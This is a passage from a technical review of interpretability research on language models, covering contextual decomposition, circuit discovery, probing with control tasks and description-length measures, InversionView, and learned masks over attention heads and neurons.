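The second experiment used sentences like *The father likes the woman, because*, where either *he* or *she* can grammatically come next, so the output can't show whether the model has linked the pronoun to the right person. The decomposition can be used to check this because it shows which noun contributed to which pronoun. Jumelet and colleagues built 500 sentences for each combination of genders, first with nouns like *king* and *bride* and then with job titles that people associate with one gender, such as *doctor* and *nurse*. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the full model preferred *he*.

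| Subject, object | Gendered nouns | Stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100 | 100 |
| male, female | 58.6 | 94.6 |
| female, male | 37.0 | 88.8 |
| female, female | 1.2 | 84.6 |

The model linked gendered nouns to the right pronouns, with female nouns contributing more to *she* and male nouns more to *he*. But the final constant is higher for *he* (7.75) than for *she* (6.09), which multiplies the odds of *he* over *she* by about five. In sentences with two female nouns, the subject's contribution alone favoured *he* only 0.8% of the time, but adding these constants raised that to 77.2%. The gate biases also favour the masculine. In this case the default is the more frequent form, as *he* was nearly four times as common as *she* in the training text, so frequency can't explain both defaults.

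Two stereotypically female jobs still led to *he* in 84.6% of sentences. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats *doctor* as male but doesn't treat *nurse* as female. The claim about *doctor* is less certain than the one about *nurse*, because their rules count some interactions with the model's bias terms as part of the phrase being read. Some of the male score for *doctor* may therefore come from the model's male default.

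### How much depends on the rules

Many different decompositions add up to the true value, and nothing in the network determines which one is correct. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018), a follow-up to the Berkeley paper, uses a simpler rule for nonlinear functions, in which β becomes tanh(β). In the example above, β would receive 0.762 and γ 0.144. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) also lists how credit is divided between a phrase and its interactions as a source of error.

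Jumelet and colleagues ran into this problem. Murdoch and colleagues had got better results by always placing the bias term first when averaging over orders, and Jumelet and colleagues originally did the same. In the example, a bias of 1 would then receive 0.762 instead of 0.602, so the convention inflates the terms on which the default result depends. They noticed this only after peer review and recomputed everything with all orders. Accuracy without bias interactions rose from 14.3% to 60.5% for singular subjects with a plural attractor, and from 82.7% to 100% for plural subjects with a singular attractor. The best reply to the objection is that the asymmetry between singular and plural survived the change, but its size depends on the convention.

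Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that β still depends on the surrounding words. A β of 1 becomes 0.602 next to a γ of 0.5, but 0.843 next to a γ of −0.5. To fix this, they sample many alternative contexts from a language model and average over them. The correlation between phrase scores and human ratings of sentiment then rose from 0.47 to 0.57 for an LSTM and from 0.31 to 0.60 for BERT. The dependence on context is a real weakness for general claims about what the model associates with the word *doctor*, but context ought to matter when explaining why the LSTM chose a verb in one particular sentence.

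### Testing the default by ablation

Contextual decomposition also analyses the LSTM's computation without intervening on it. The "subject only" scores come from discarding γ at the end, after the gates have processed the whole sentence, so they don't show what the LSTM would do given only the subject. Jumelet and colleagues describe the link between plural subjects and plural verbs as causal, but this method can't establish causation.

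Ablations of Italian models also support a singular default. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each model's units by their effect on agreement and removed up to ten, starting with the most important. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after they removed two units. As they removed more, every model fell below chance, choosing the singular verb most of the time. The singular attractor could have caused some of these errors, but a plural attractor lowered accuracy less on sentences with singular subjects, so the models seem to lean towards the singular.

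They found no such default for gender. Removing three units reduced accuracy on Italian adjective agreement to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. Both are close to chance, and neither is clearly below it. Adjective endings differ from English pronouns, so this doesn't refute the result about *he*, but the masculine default lacks the kind of support that the singular one has.

Not all models favour the singular throughout training. The models in *Language acquisition* (2023) favoured plural verbs early on. They lost this preference on the sentence types they learned first, but kept it throughout training on the later ones.

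### From words to attention heads

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, turned the method into a tool for finding circuits. Yu, who had co-written the 2018 paper, was again one of the researchers. The main change is in what β stands for. It no longer represents chosen words but the unusual part of one attention head's output, meaning its difference from that head's average over a set of comparison sentences:

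$$\beta_s = a_s(x) - \mu_s, \qquad \gamma_s = \mu_s$$

Here $a_s(x)$ is the output of head $s$ on the current sentence and $\mu_s$ is the average. The method carries this split forward through the later layers and measures how much of it reaches a target $t$, such as another head:

$$R(s,t) = \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

The double bars stand for the sum of a vector's absolute values. The search starts at the output, keeps the heads with the highest scores, drops any whose removal doesn't hurt performance, and then looks for the heads that feed into the ones it kept. Hsu and colleagues follow the strict 2018 rule inside an attention head. If β supplies the information but γ directs attention to it, that share goes to γ, whereas the Amsterdam rule for gates would keep it in β.

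They tested the method on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand. One is to complete *When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to* with *Mary*. Another is to predict a later year, and the third is to predict the next variable name in program documentation. The scores separated the heads in the manual circuits from the rest with an average area under the curve of 97%, where 50% is chance. The search took seconds, while ACDC, an automated method based on activation patching, often took hours and did no better. Edge attribution patching, a faster approximation to patching, took about as long as the new method but matched the manual circuits slightly less well on two of the three tasks.

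This use of decomposition partly avoids the objection that decomposition isn't an intervention. The researchers use it only to choose candidate heads, then use ablation to test whether the resulting circuit works alone. The circuits reached the full model's performance with fewer heads than edge attribution patching needed, though manual circuits of the same size did better still. For the *Mary* task, the best circuit used 0.4% of the nodes, counting each head separately at each word position. These figures cover only attention heads, since the researchers left all the feed-forward blocks in place. They also had to tune by hand how many heads to keep at each step.

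The score has no sign, so it also selects heads that push against the right answer. This helped on the *Mary* task, where the known circuit includes heads that lower the score of the correct name, but it's a drawback if one wants only the heads that support an answer. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, put the sign back. They studied how Llama 3.2 judges the sentiment of ordinary Indonesian text, where no matched comparison sentences exist, so they took the average $\mu_s$ over equal numbers of examples with each label. They then scored each head's contribution along the direction that separates the correct label from the others in the unembedding:

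$$R(s,t) = \frac{\beta_{s \to t} \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert_2}, \qquad v = u_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}(u_{\text{other}})$$

In the billion-parameter model, this picked out a circuit of about 63 of the 512 heads. With only those heads active, the model kept 81% of its accuracy, compared with 43% for the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. Disabling the circuit cut accuracy by 53%, while disabling the random heads cut it by 14%.

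Nur'aini and colleagues also used the circuit to adapt the model to four related languages, including Javanese and Acehnese, with 25 to 100 examples each. They retrained only the circuit's heads and the normalisation layers, about 2.4% of the parameters. This was competitive with retraining everything, and it preserved the model's existing abilities in Indonesian most consistently. But retraining heads outside the circuit sometimes improved accuracy in the new languages too, so heads that a model doesn't use for a task in one language can still learn it in another.

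## How to measure what a probe finds

Contextual decomposition works on the network's own arithmetic, but a probe's accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself has learned. In 2018, Zhang and Bowman's probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network as from a trained one. The untrained network contained no grammar, but its hidden states still differed from word to word, so a probe with enough examples could itself learn which words are usually nouns.

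### Random tags

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn in this way. They worked at Stanford on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has a bottom layer of word vectors that ignore context (layer 0) and two recurrent layers above it. The linguistic task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. If *cat* drew "adverb", then every *cat* was an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

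$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

On ELMo's first recurrent layer, three probes with nearly identical accuracy differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

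Researchers usually constrained a probe with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but this did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights helped, but only at particular settings that researchers had to find by trial and error.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on an untrained recurrent network and 31.4 on ELMo's second recurrent layer. Its accuracy was 96.3% and 96.6% respectively, which on its own would suggest that training had added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that a word's identity is easier to read from the untrained network, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the tag.

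The same figures show that the control score also depends on the hidden states, which is a weakness in the method. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it, but the same linear probe scored about 76% on random tags with the untrained network and 65% with the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into the same problem with a method that prompts the model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier. That method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

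### Sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, looked for a measure that would not require tuning the probe. Both worked at Edinburgh and Amsterdam. They turned to the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

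Suppose that a sender has both the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, while a receiver has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same probe, which gives each label a probability, the cost would be

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to send, and one to which it gives 0.95 takes 0.07 bits. Without a probe, $n$ labels of $K$ possible kinds take $n \log_2 K$ bits. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender has to send that too, and a probe that has memorised thousands of words takes many bits. Voita and Titov computed this total in two ways.

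The online code never transmits the probe. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on its architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, the sender uses it to encode the next block, both train again on everything sent so far, and so on:

$$L^{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

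Here $B_1, \dots, B_S$ are the blocks, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first one, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. Take 40 labels that can each be singular or plural:

| Labels | Probability of the right label | Bits per label | Bits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 11 to 20 | 0.8 | 0.322 | 3.2 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.95 | 0.074 | 1.5 |

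The total is about 14.7 bits, compared with 40 without a probe. Suppose the labels are harder to learn, and the probe still gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 in the second block before reaching 0.95 in the third. The total rises to 21.5 bits, even though both probes end up equally good. The online code is therefore shorter for hidden states from which a probe learns quickly. In the real experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%.

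The variational code does transmit the probe. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, so that a weight whose exact value hardly matters can stay vague and costs little to send:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\,[L(w)]$$

The distribution $\alpha$ is what the two sides assume about the probe's weights before training, and $\beta$ is the distribution that training produces. The first term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, which gives the code length for the probe. The second term gives the code length for the labels, averaged over weights $w$ drawn from $\beta$. Here $L(w)$ is the value of $L$ given above for a probe with weights $w$. Training minimises the sum of the two terms. Voita and Titov chose an $\alpha$ that favours weights of zero, so training also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

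### Where accuracy and codelength disagree

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, a type with very low selectivity. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags. Codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits), and encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kbits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
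|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a layer 0 vector depends only on the word, which is enough to look up a random tag but not to tell whether *love* is a noun or a verb. Yet the random tags took at least 60% more bits to send. Training left a larger variational probe for the random tags, and a larger probe takes more bits to describe. For real tags at layer 0, the trained probe kept 33 of 1,000 inputs to its second layer and 49 of 1,000 to its third. For random tags, it kept 214 and 137.

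Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the real tags was shorter with all ten. Which recurrent layer had the higher accuracy on real tags depended on the random seed. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. By codelength, layer 1 was clearly better with every seed.

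That ranking conflicts with selectivity, which is higher at layer 2 in both studies. If word identity is easy to read at layer 1 and helps predict the tag, it shortens the code but counts against the layer in a comparison by selectivity. The appropriate measure depends on whether the researcher considers knowing a word's usual tag part of knowing its part of speech.

The other test replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. Codelength separated the trained model from the randomised one on seven tasks, which included naming phrases and finding what a pronoun refers to. For part-of-speech tags, the trained first layer gave an accuracy of 97.8% and an online code of 192 kbits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kbits for the random one. Codelength's advantage over accuracy is smaller here than it looks, because the random layer led to almost twice as many errors, and comparing error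 rates would also have shown the difference. The one exception was the pronoun task, where the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 kbits) than for the trained one (56.8), although the online code was shorter for the trained model.

### The sentence already contains the answer

Hewitt and Liang, like Voita and Titov, assumed that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected this. They were mostly at Cambridge, with Cotterell also at ETH Zurich. If probing means asking how much information a hidden state $R$ carries about a label $T$, they argued, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

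$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but the cross-entropy of a probe $q$, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, is never smaller. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, one should use the best probe available, however complex, and the question of whether the probe "just learned the task" is meaningless.

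The argument then undermines probing itself. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, holds that no computation on $S$ can add information about $T$:

$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, as long as BERT never gives two different sentences the same states. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. The states are computed from the sentence, so they can't add information about its grammar, and they lose none because one could in principle work back from them to the sentence. The same would hold for a BERT with random weights that kept all sentences distinct, so a perfect probe would give the same result for the trained and untrained networks.

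In place of control tasks, they proposed control functions. A control function $c$ removes something from the hidden state, and the gain is the information that goes with it:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Their main control function replaced BERT's vector for each word with the word's fastText vector, which is built from pieces of the word's spelling and is the same in every context. The gain therefore measures how much the context contributes. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying depth and size and kept the best. The table shows four of the eleven languages, with uncertainty in bits per word and gains as percentages of $H(T)$. The last column is for a second task, naming the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object.

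| Language | Tag uncertainty left, BERT | Tag uncertainty left, fastText | Gain, tags | Gain, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% | 1.2% |

BERT outperformed fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five of the eleven languages. It outperformed fastText on grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most 12.2%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most words are so unambiguous that tagging reveals little about context.

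The true gains can't be negative, because one can recover the word from BERT's vector, so that vector must contain at least as much information as fastText's. As *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also notes, the error in an estimated gain is the difference between how badly the two probes fit, so it is small only when both fit about equally well. The information in BERT's vectors was hard to extract in practice. In Turkish, with almost 38,000 words to learn from, the best of 50 probes still got less out of them than another probe got out of fastText's.

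This is also the best answer to the argument from mutual information. Encrypting every sentence with a fixed key preserves all its mutual information with the tags, but hardly any reader could use the result. The later parts of a network are also limited in what they can extract, since an attention head accesses a hidden state through a few matrices and the unembedding through one. So it matters whether training has put grammatical information into a form that such components can use, and total mutual information can't show this. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this point and urged the field to define ease of extraction rigorously, though they didn't attempt it in that paper.

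Voita and Titov's codelength already provided one definition of how easily a property can be decoded. They noted that mutual information limits how far any probe can compress the labels, and that describing the probe itself adds to the codelength. If Pimentel and colleagues are right, studies that report only whether a property is decodable provide no evidence about the network. Their argument does not affect studies that compare how easily it can be decoded.

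### How quickly a probe learns

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, offered their own definition. They measured information from the point of view of a learner that has seen only $N$ labelled examples, $d_N$:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

The first term is the learner's average loss per label without the hidden states, and the second is its average loss with them. In the example with 40 labels, if singular and plural are equally common, the value is 0.68 bits after ten examples and 0.93 after twenty. It starts at zero and, if the learner is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, approaches the ordinary mutual information as the number of examples grows. The 2020 result therefore still holds, but only with unlimited data. With limited data, the data-processing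 inequality doesn't apply, and a network can make the information in a sentence more accessible.

The value can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to predict grammatical relations in English. With only a few training examples, the probes did worse with hidden states from BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, than with no hidden states, because they overfitted the long vectors. FastText's vectors helped even with so few examples. With more data, ALBERT was the most informative in English. For part-of-speech tags in Basque, Marathi and Turkish, BERT was about as informative as fastText.

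By this stage the two sides were measuring much the same thing. The online code adds up the bits needed to encode each label as the probe learns. This sum is the area under a learning curve, and Pimentel and Cotterell plot the curve itself. They object that a codelength grows without limit as the dataset grows, while their measure settles at a fixed value. This is a good reason not to compare codelengths across datasets of different sizes, but Voita and Titov compared layers and models on the same labels, where the objection doesn't apply.

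Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, approached the problem from Bayesian statistics, again with Cotterell. They asked how well a representation $R$ prepares a probe for a task, and measured this by the evidence, which is the probability that a type of probe $P$ gives to the correct labels $\pi$ when one averages over all its possible weights:

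$$\max_P \; \log p(\pi \mid R, P), \qquad p(\pi \mid R, P) = \int p(\pi \mid R, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

The evidence is highest for a probe of intermediate flexibility. One that is too simple can't produce the labels with any weights, and one that is too flexible can produce almost any set of labels, so it gives little probability to the correct one. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a description length, and the variational code is an upper bound on it. Immer and colleagues used the probe that best suits each representation, whereas Voita and Titov used the same probe for every layer.

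Random vectors did not beat trained ones on any of the 28 tasks, but this is a weaker test than it sounds. One set of random vectors was new for every word in every sentence, so it contained no information, and the other identified only the word. Zhang and Bowman's puzzle concerned untrained networks, whose states still carry information about the sentence. On the word-level tasks, the best probe for trained vectors usually had at least one hidden layer, so a linear probe isn't automatically the neutral choice. Even linear probes could overfit. FastText was better than BERT for verb tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, where words contain long chains of suffixes that FastText's spelling pieces capture well. BERT was better for grammatical relations in all six languages.

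### Controls and alternatives since

Description-length probes later became part of a Copenhagen framework for testing explanations. Control tasks are also still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property, which is reasonable only if "encode" means "make easy to read".

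Researchers now also design controls for the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, so they had picked up more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

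All of these methods require the researcher to choose a property in advance. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, avoided this by generating inputs instead of predicting labels. The team came from Saarland University, EPFL and Microsoft Research India. For a hidden state $z$, they look for the inputs that the network represents in nearly the same way:

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

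Here $f(x)$ is the network's state for input $x$, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. There are too many inputs to search, so Huang and colleagues train a second model, the decoder, to reconstruct inputs from hidden states. They use it to generate many candidates, run each through the original network and check the actual distance. A person looks for what the candidates within $\epsilon$ have in common. If they are all sentences about John that differ in everything else, the state encodes that the subject is John.

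In one experiment, a small transformer had to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. Partway through the first layer, inputs with similar activations all shared the letter, but their counts varied. After that layer's feed-forward block, they shared the count too. In the next layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, they still shared the count, but their letters could differ. A probe could have tested for each of these patterns, but only if someone had thought to look for it. Activation patching confirmed the route the count took through the network.

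Another transformer learned to add three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that it didn't consistently pass a carry from the ones column all the way to the hundreds. In 345 + 155, for example, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the ones. All of the model's mistakes came from this failure. Huang and colleagues also applied the method to the circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small for the task about Mary and John. Their interpretation differed from the earlier one for only three of the circuit's 26 attention heads.

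The argument from mutual information also applies to InversionView, in a new form. If a network gives every input a different state, then with a threshold of zero the only match would be the original input, and the state would appear to encode everything. The threshold separates prominent information from what is merely present, and Huang and colleagues adjusted it until the matching inputs showed a coherent pattern. Their distances also weight every dimension of the state equally, although a later component may depend on a direction in which the state hardly varies. The decoder can miss whole groups of matching inputs, so they checked it by listing inputs exhaustively in one experiment and by constructing counterexamples in others. The largest model they tried was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, where they examined only a few attention heads in the upper layers.

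## Learned masks over heads and neurons

Lakretz and colleagues found the LSTM's number units by switching off one unit at a time. This can miss units that matter only in combination, and nobody can test every combination, since 1,300 units can form more than 100 billion sets of four. In three papers from 2019 to 2021, Titov and his colleagues in Edinburgh and Amsterdam instead put a gate with a value between 0 and 1 on each component and trained the gates, with a penalty for each component selected, until only a small set was left.

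### A gate that gradient descent can train

Gradient descent computes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. If a switch is on whenever its parameter is above zero, moving the parameter from 0.70 to 0.71 leaves the switch on and the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, and gives no information about how to adjust the parameter. The output changes only at the threshold, where it jumps. The same is true of the number of switches that are on, which the researcher wants to penalise.

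One way around this is REINFORCE, which flips the switches at random and raises the probability of settings that work well, but its gradients are very noisy. Another is to use an ordinary sigmoid gate, which trains easily but never reaches exactly zero, so a component that looks switched off can still pass on information.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, designed a gate that avoids both problems, the hard concrete gate. They worked in Amsterdam and at OpenAI and wanted to make networks smaller, not to interpret them. Each time the network runs, the gate draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

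$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = 1.2\,s - 0.1, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\log\alpha$ is the trainable parameter and $\beta$ is fixed at 2/3. With $\log\alpha = 0$, three draws give these values:

| Draw $u$ | Sigmoid $s$ | Stretched $\bar{s}$ | Gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
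| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1 |

The stretching step takes some values below 0 or above 1, and clipping then makes the gate exactly closed or exactly open. When a draw lands in between, $z$ changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so there is a gradient to follow. The penalty is smooth as well, because it applies to the probability that the gate is open at all:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \lambda \sum_i P(z_i \neq 0), \qquad P(z_i \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_i - \beta \log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

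This probability is 0.83 when $\log\alpha$ is 0 and 0.03 when it is −5. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. After training, the researcher fixes each gate as open or closed.

### Ten heads out of 48

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, applied these gates to the attention heads of translation models. These models have an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The encoder had six layers of eight heads. Before removing any of these 48 heads, the researchers looked for ones with recognisable roles.

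A positional head puts its largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position, such as the previous word, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head puts its largest weight on a word in a particular grammatical relation clearly more often than a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation. The table shows how often, in per cent, the best head and this rule pick the related word in two English-to-Russian models, one trained on the WMT translation benchmark and the other on film subtitles.

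| Relation | WMT: head / rule | Subtitles: head / rule |
|---|---|---|
| verb to its subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| verb to its object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| noun to its adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |

The heads for subjects and objects track something beyond distance. The evidence that the adjective heads do too is weak, because English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head that used only position would do nearly as well.

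Every model also had one head in the first layer that pointed to rare words. In the subtitles model, this head pointed to the rarest token in the sentence 66% of the time and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens.

Voita and colleagues then added the gates to the trained model and continued training with the penalty. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a standard score. On WMT, a model with 10 encoder heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model, which scored about 30. On subtitles, they removed 44 of the 48 heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.25 points. Heads with recognisable roles were removed last, and a model with 17 heads still had all of the roles.

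However, the encoder's weights continued to train along with the gates. The researchers froze only the decoder, so that it could not take over functions from the encoder. Functions still shifted between heads within the encoder, and as the number of heads fell, some positional heads began to track syntax too. The experiment therefore shows that a translation model can work with ten encoder heads, but not that the original model relied on those ten alone.

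The surplus heads may still help during training. When the researchers gated all 144 heads in the subtitles model, including the decoder's, 28 heads were enough for a BLEU score of 32.27, compared with 32.4 for the full model. A model trained from scratch with the same 28 heads reached only 31.84.

### Masks that come from the hidden states

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, put the gates on the model's input words and left its weights unchanged. One way to find which words matter is to delete as many as possible without changing the prediction. They argue that doing this separately for each example is misleading, because a word that can be deleted may still have influenced the decision. They call this hindsight bias.

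A toy task shows the problem. A small network reads up to ten digits and has to decide, for example, whether there are more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, a single 8 would also have given yes, so the search deletes all the other digits. But the network must have counted both the 8s and the 1s to be right over 99% of the time.

Their method, DiffMask, trains small classifiers to predict the mask from the model's own hidden states, across the whole dataset. For a chosen layer $\ell$, the classifiers at that layer and every layer below it each vote on whether to keep word $i$, and a single vote against is enough to remove it:

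$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = z_i\,x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b$$

A learned vector $b$ replaces the removed words, since a vector of zeros might be meaningful to the model. The model then runs again on the masked input. The mask is trained to keep as few words as possible while keeping the new output close to the original.

The toy network's first layer compares each digit with the two digits in the question and passes the result to a GRU. The hidden states after the first layer form separate groups for digits that are in the question and digits that aren't, so the GRU must do the counting. A correct attribution therefore gives equal credit to every 8 and every 1. DiffMask scored 0.00 on a measure of distance from this attribution, where 0 is perfect and 0.69 is the maximum. The exact deletion search and integrated gradients, a common attribution method, both scored 0.27.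 DiffMask also showed that the first layer picks out the digits in the question. It could not rule out any digits from the raw input, but from the states after that layer it dropped everything except the 8s and 1s.

On a real question, *Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?*, the deletion search kept little more than the answer and deleted the question. DiffMask kept the question, the verb and the names that could have been answers. The classifiers could rule out the hotel where the team stayed only after 13 to 16 of BERT's 24 layers.

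The claim about layers has weaker support than the claim about words. Running the model on the masked input tests whether its output depends on the removed words. But the classifiers are probes, which show what can be decoded at layer 13 and not whether BERT's later layers use it.

When De Cao and colleagues trained a mask and a replacement vector $b$ for one sentence at a time, the method removed every hidden state in whichever layer they chose. This happened because $b$ had learned to produce the right output for that sentence. Sharing $b$ across the dataset prevents this, since one constant vector can't supply a different answer for each example.

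### Changing a verb with five neurons

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, returned to the Wikipedia LSTM, with Hupkes again among the researchers. This time the aim was to change the prediction by altering as few units as possible. The mask $m$ marks the units to overwrite, and $b$ holds the values to write into them:

$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b$$

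The researchers trained a mask and values to make the model prefer the other verb form, penalizing both the number of units changed and changes to the predictions for other words. They did the same for *he* and *she* in sentences that pair an occupation, such as economist, with a pronoun. They counted an intervention as successful if it reversed the model's preference.

| Prediction | Words at which the units change | Success (%) | Units changed, on average |
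|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | subject only | 88.8 | 5.0 |
| Verb number | all | 99.3 | 3.3 |
| Pronoun | subject only | 95.8 | 5.7 |
| Pronoun | all | 100 | 3.3 |

When the method made changes at every word, it chose the two number units from the ablation study, unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also chose units 79 and 498 in every run, though the ablation study had not found them. When it made changes only at the subject, it chose neither 776 nor 988. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units chosen in this second case start the storage of the number, while other units or the memory cells hold it. This would fit how an LSTM works, since the mask overwrites a unit's output but leaves its memory intact.

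They conclude that these small groups of neurons have no other discernible role, but the evidence doesn't fully support this because they tested for side effects on template sentences, with only 20 subject and object nouns and 15 verbs in the number task. Many of the learned values are close to −1 or 1, the limits of an LSTM unit's output, and the units may rarely reach these values on ordinary text. So about five units can control the verb, but the model may not normally depend on them that much. The evidence is stronger for unit 776, which ablation had also identified.

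### What takes the place of a removed part

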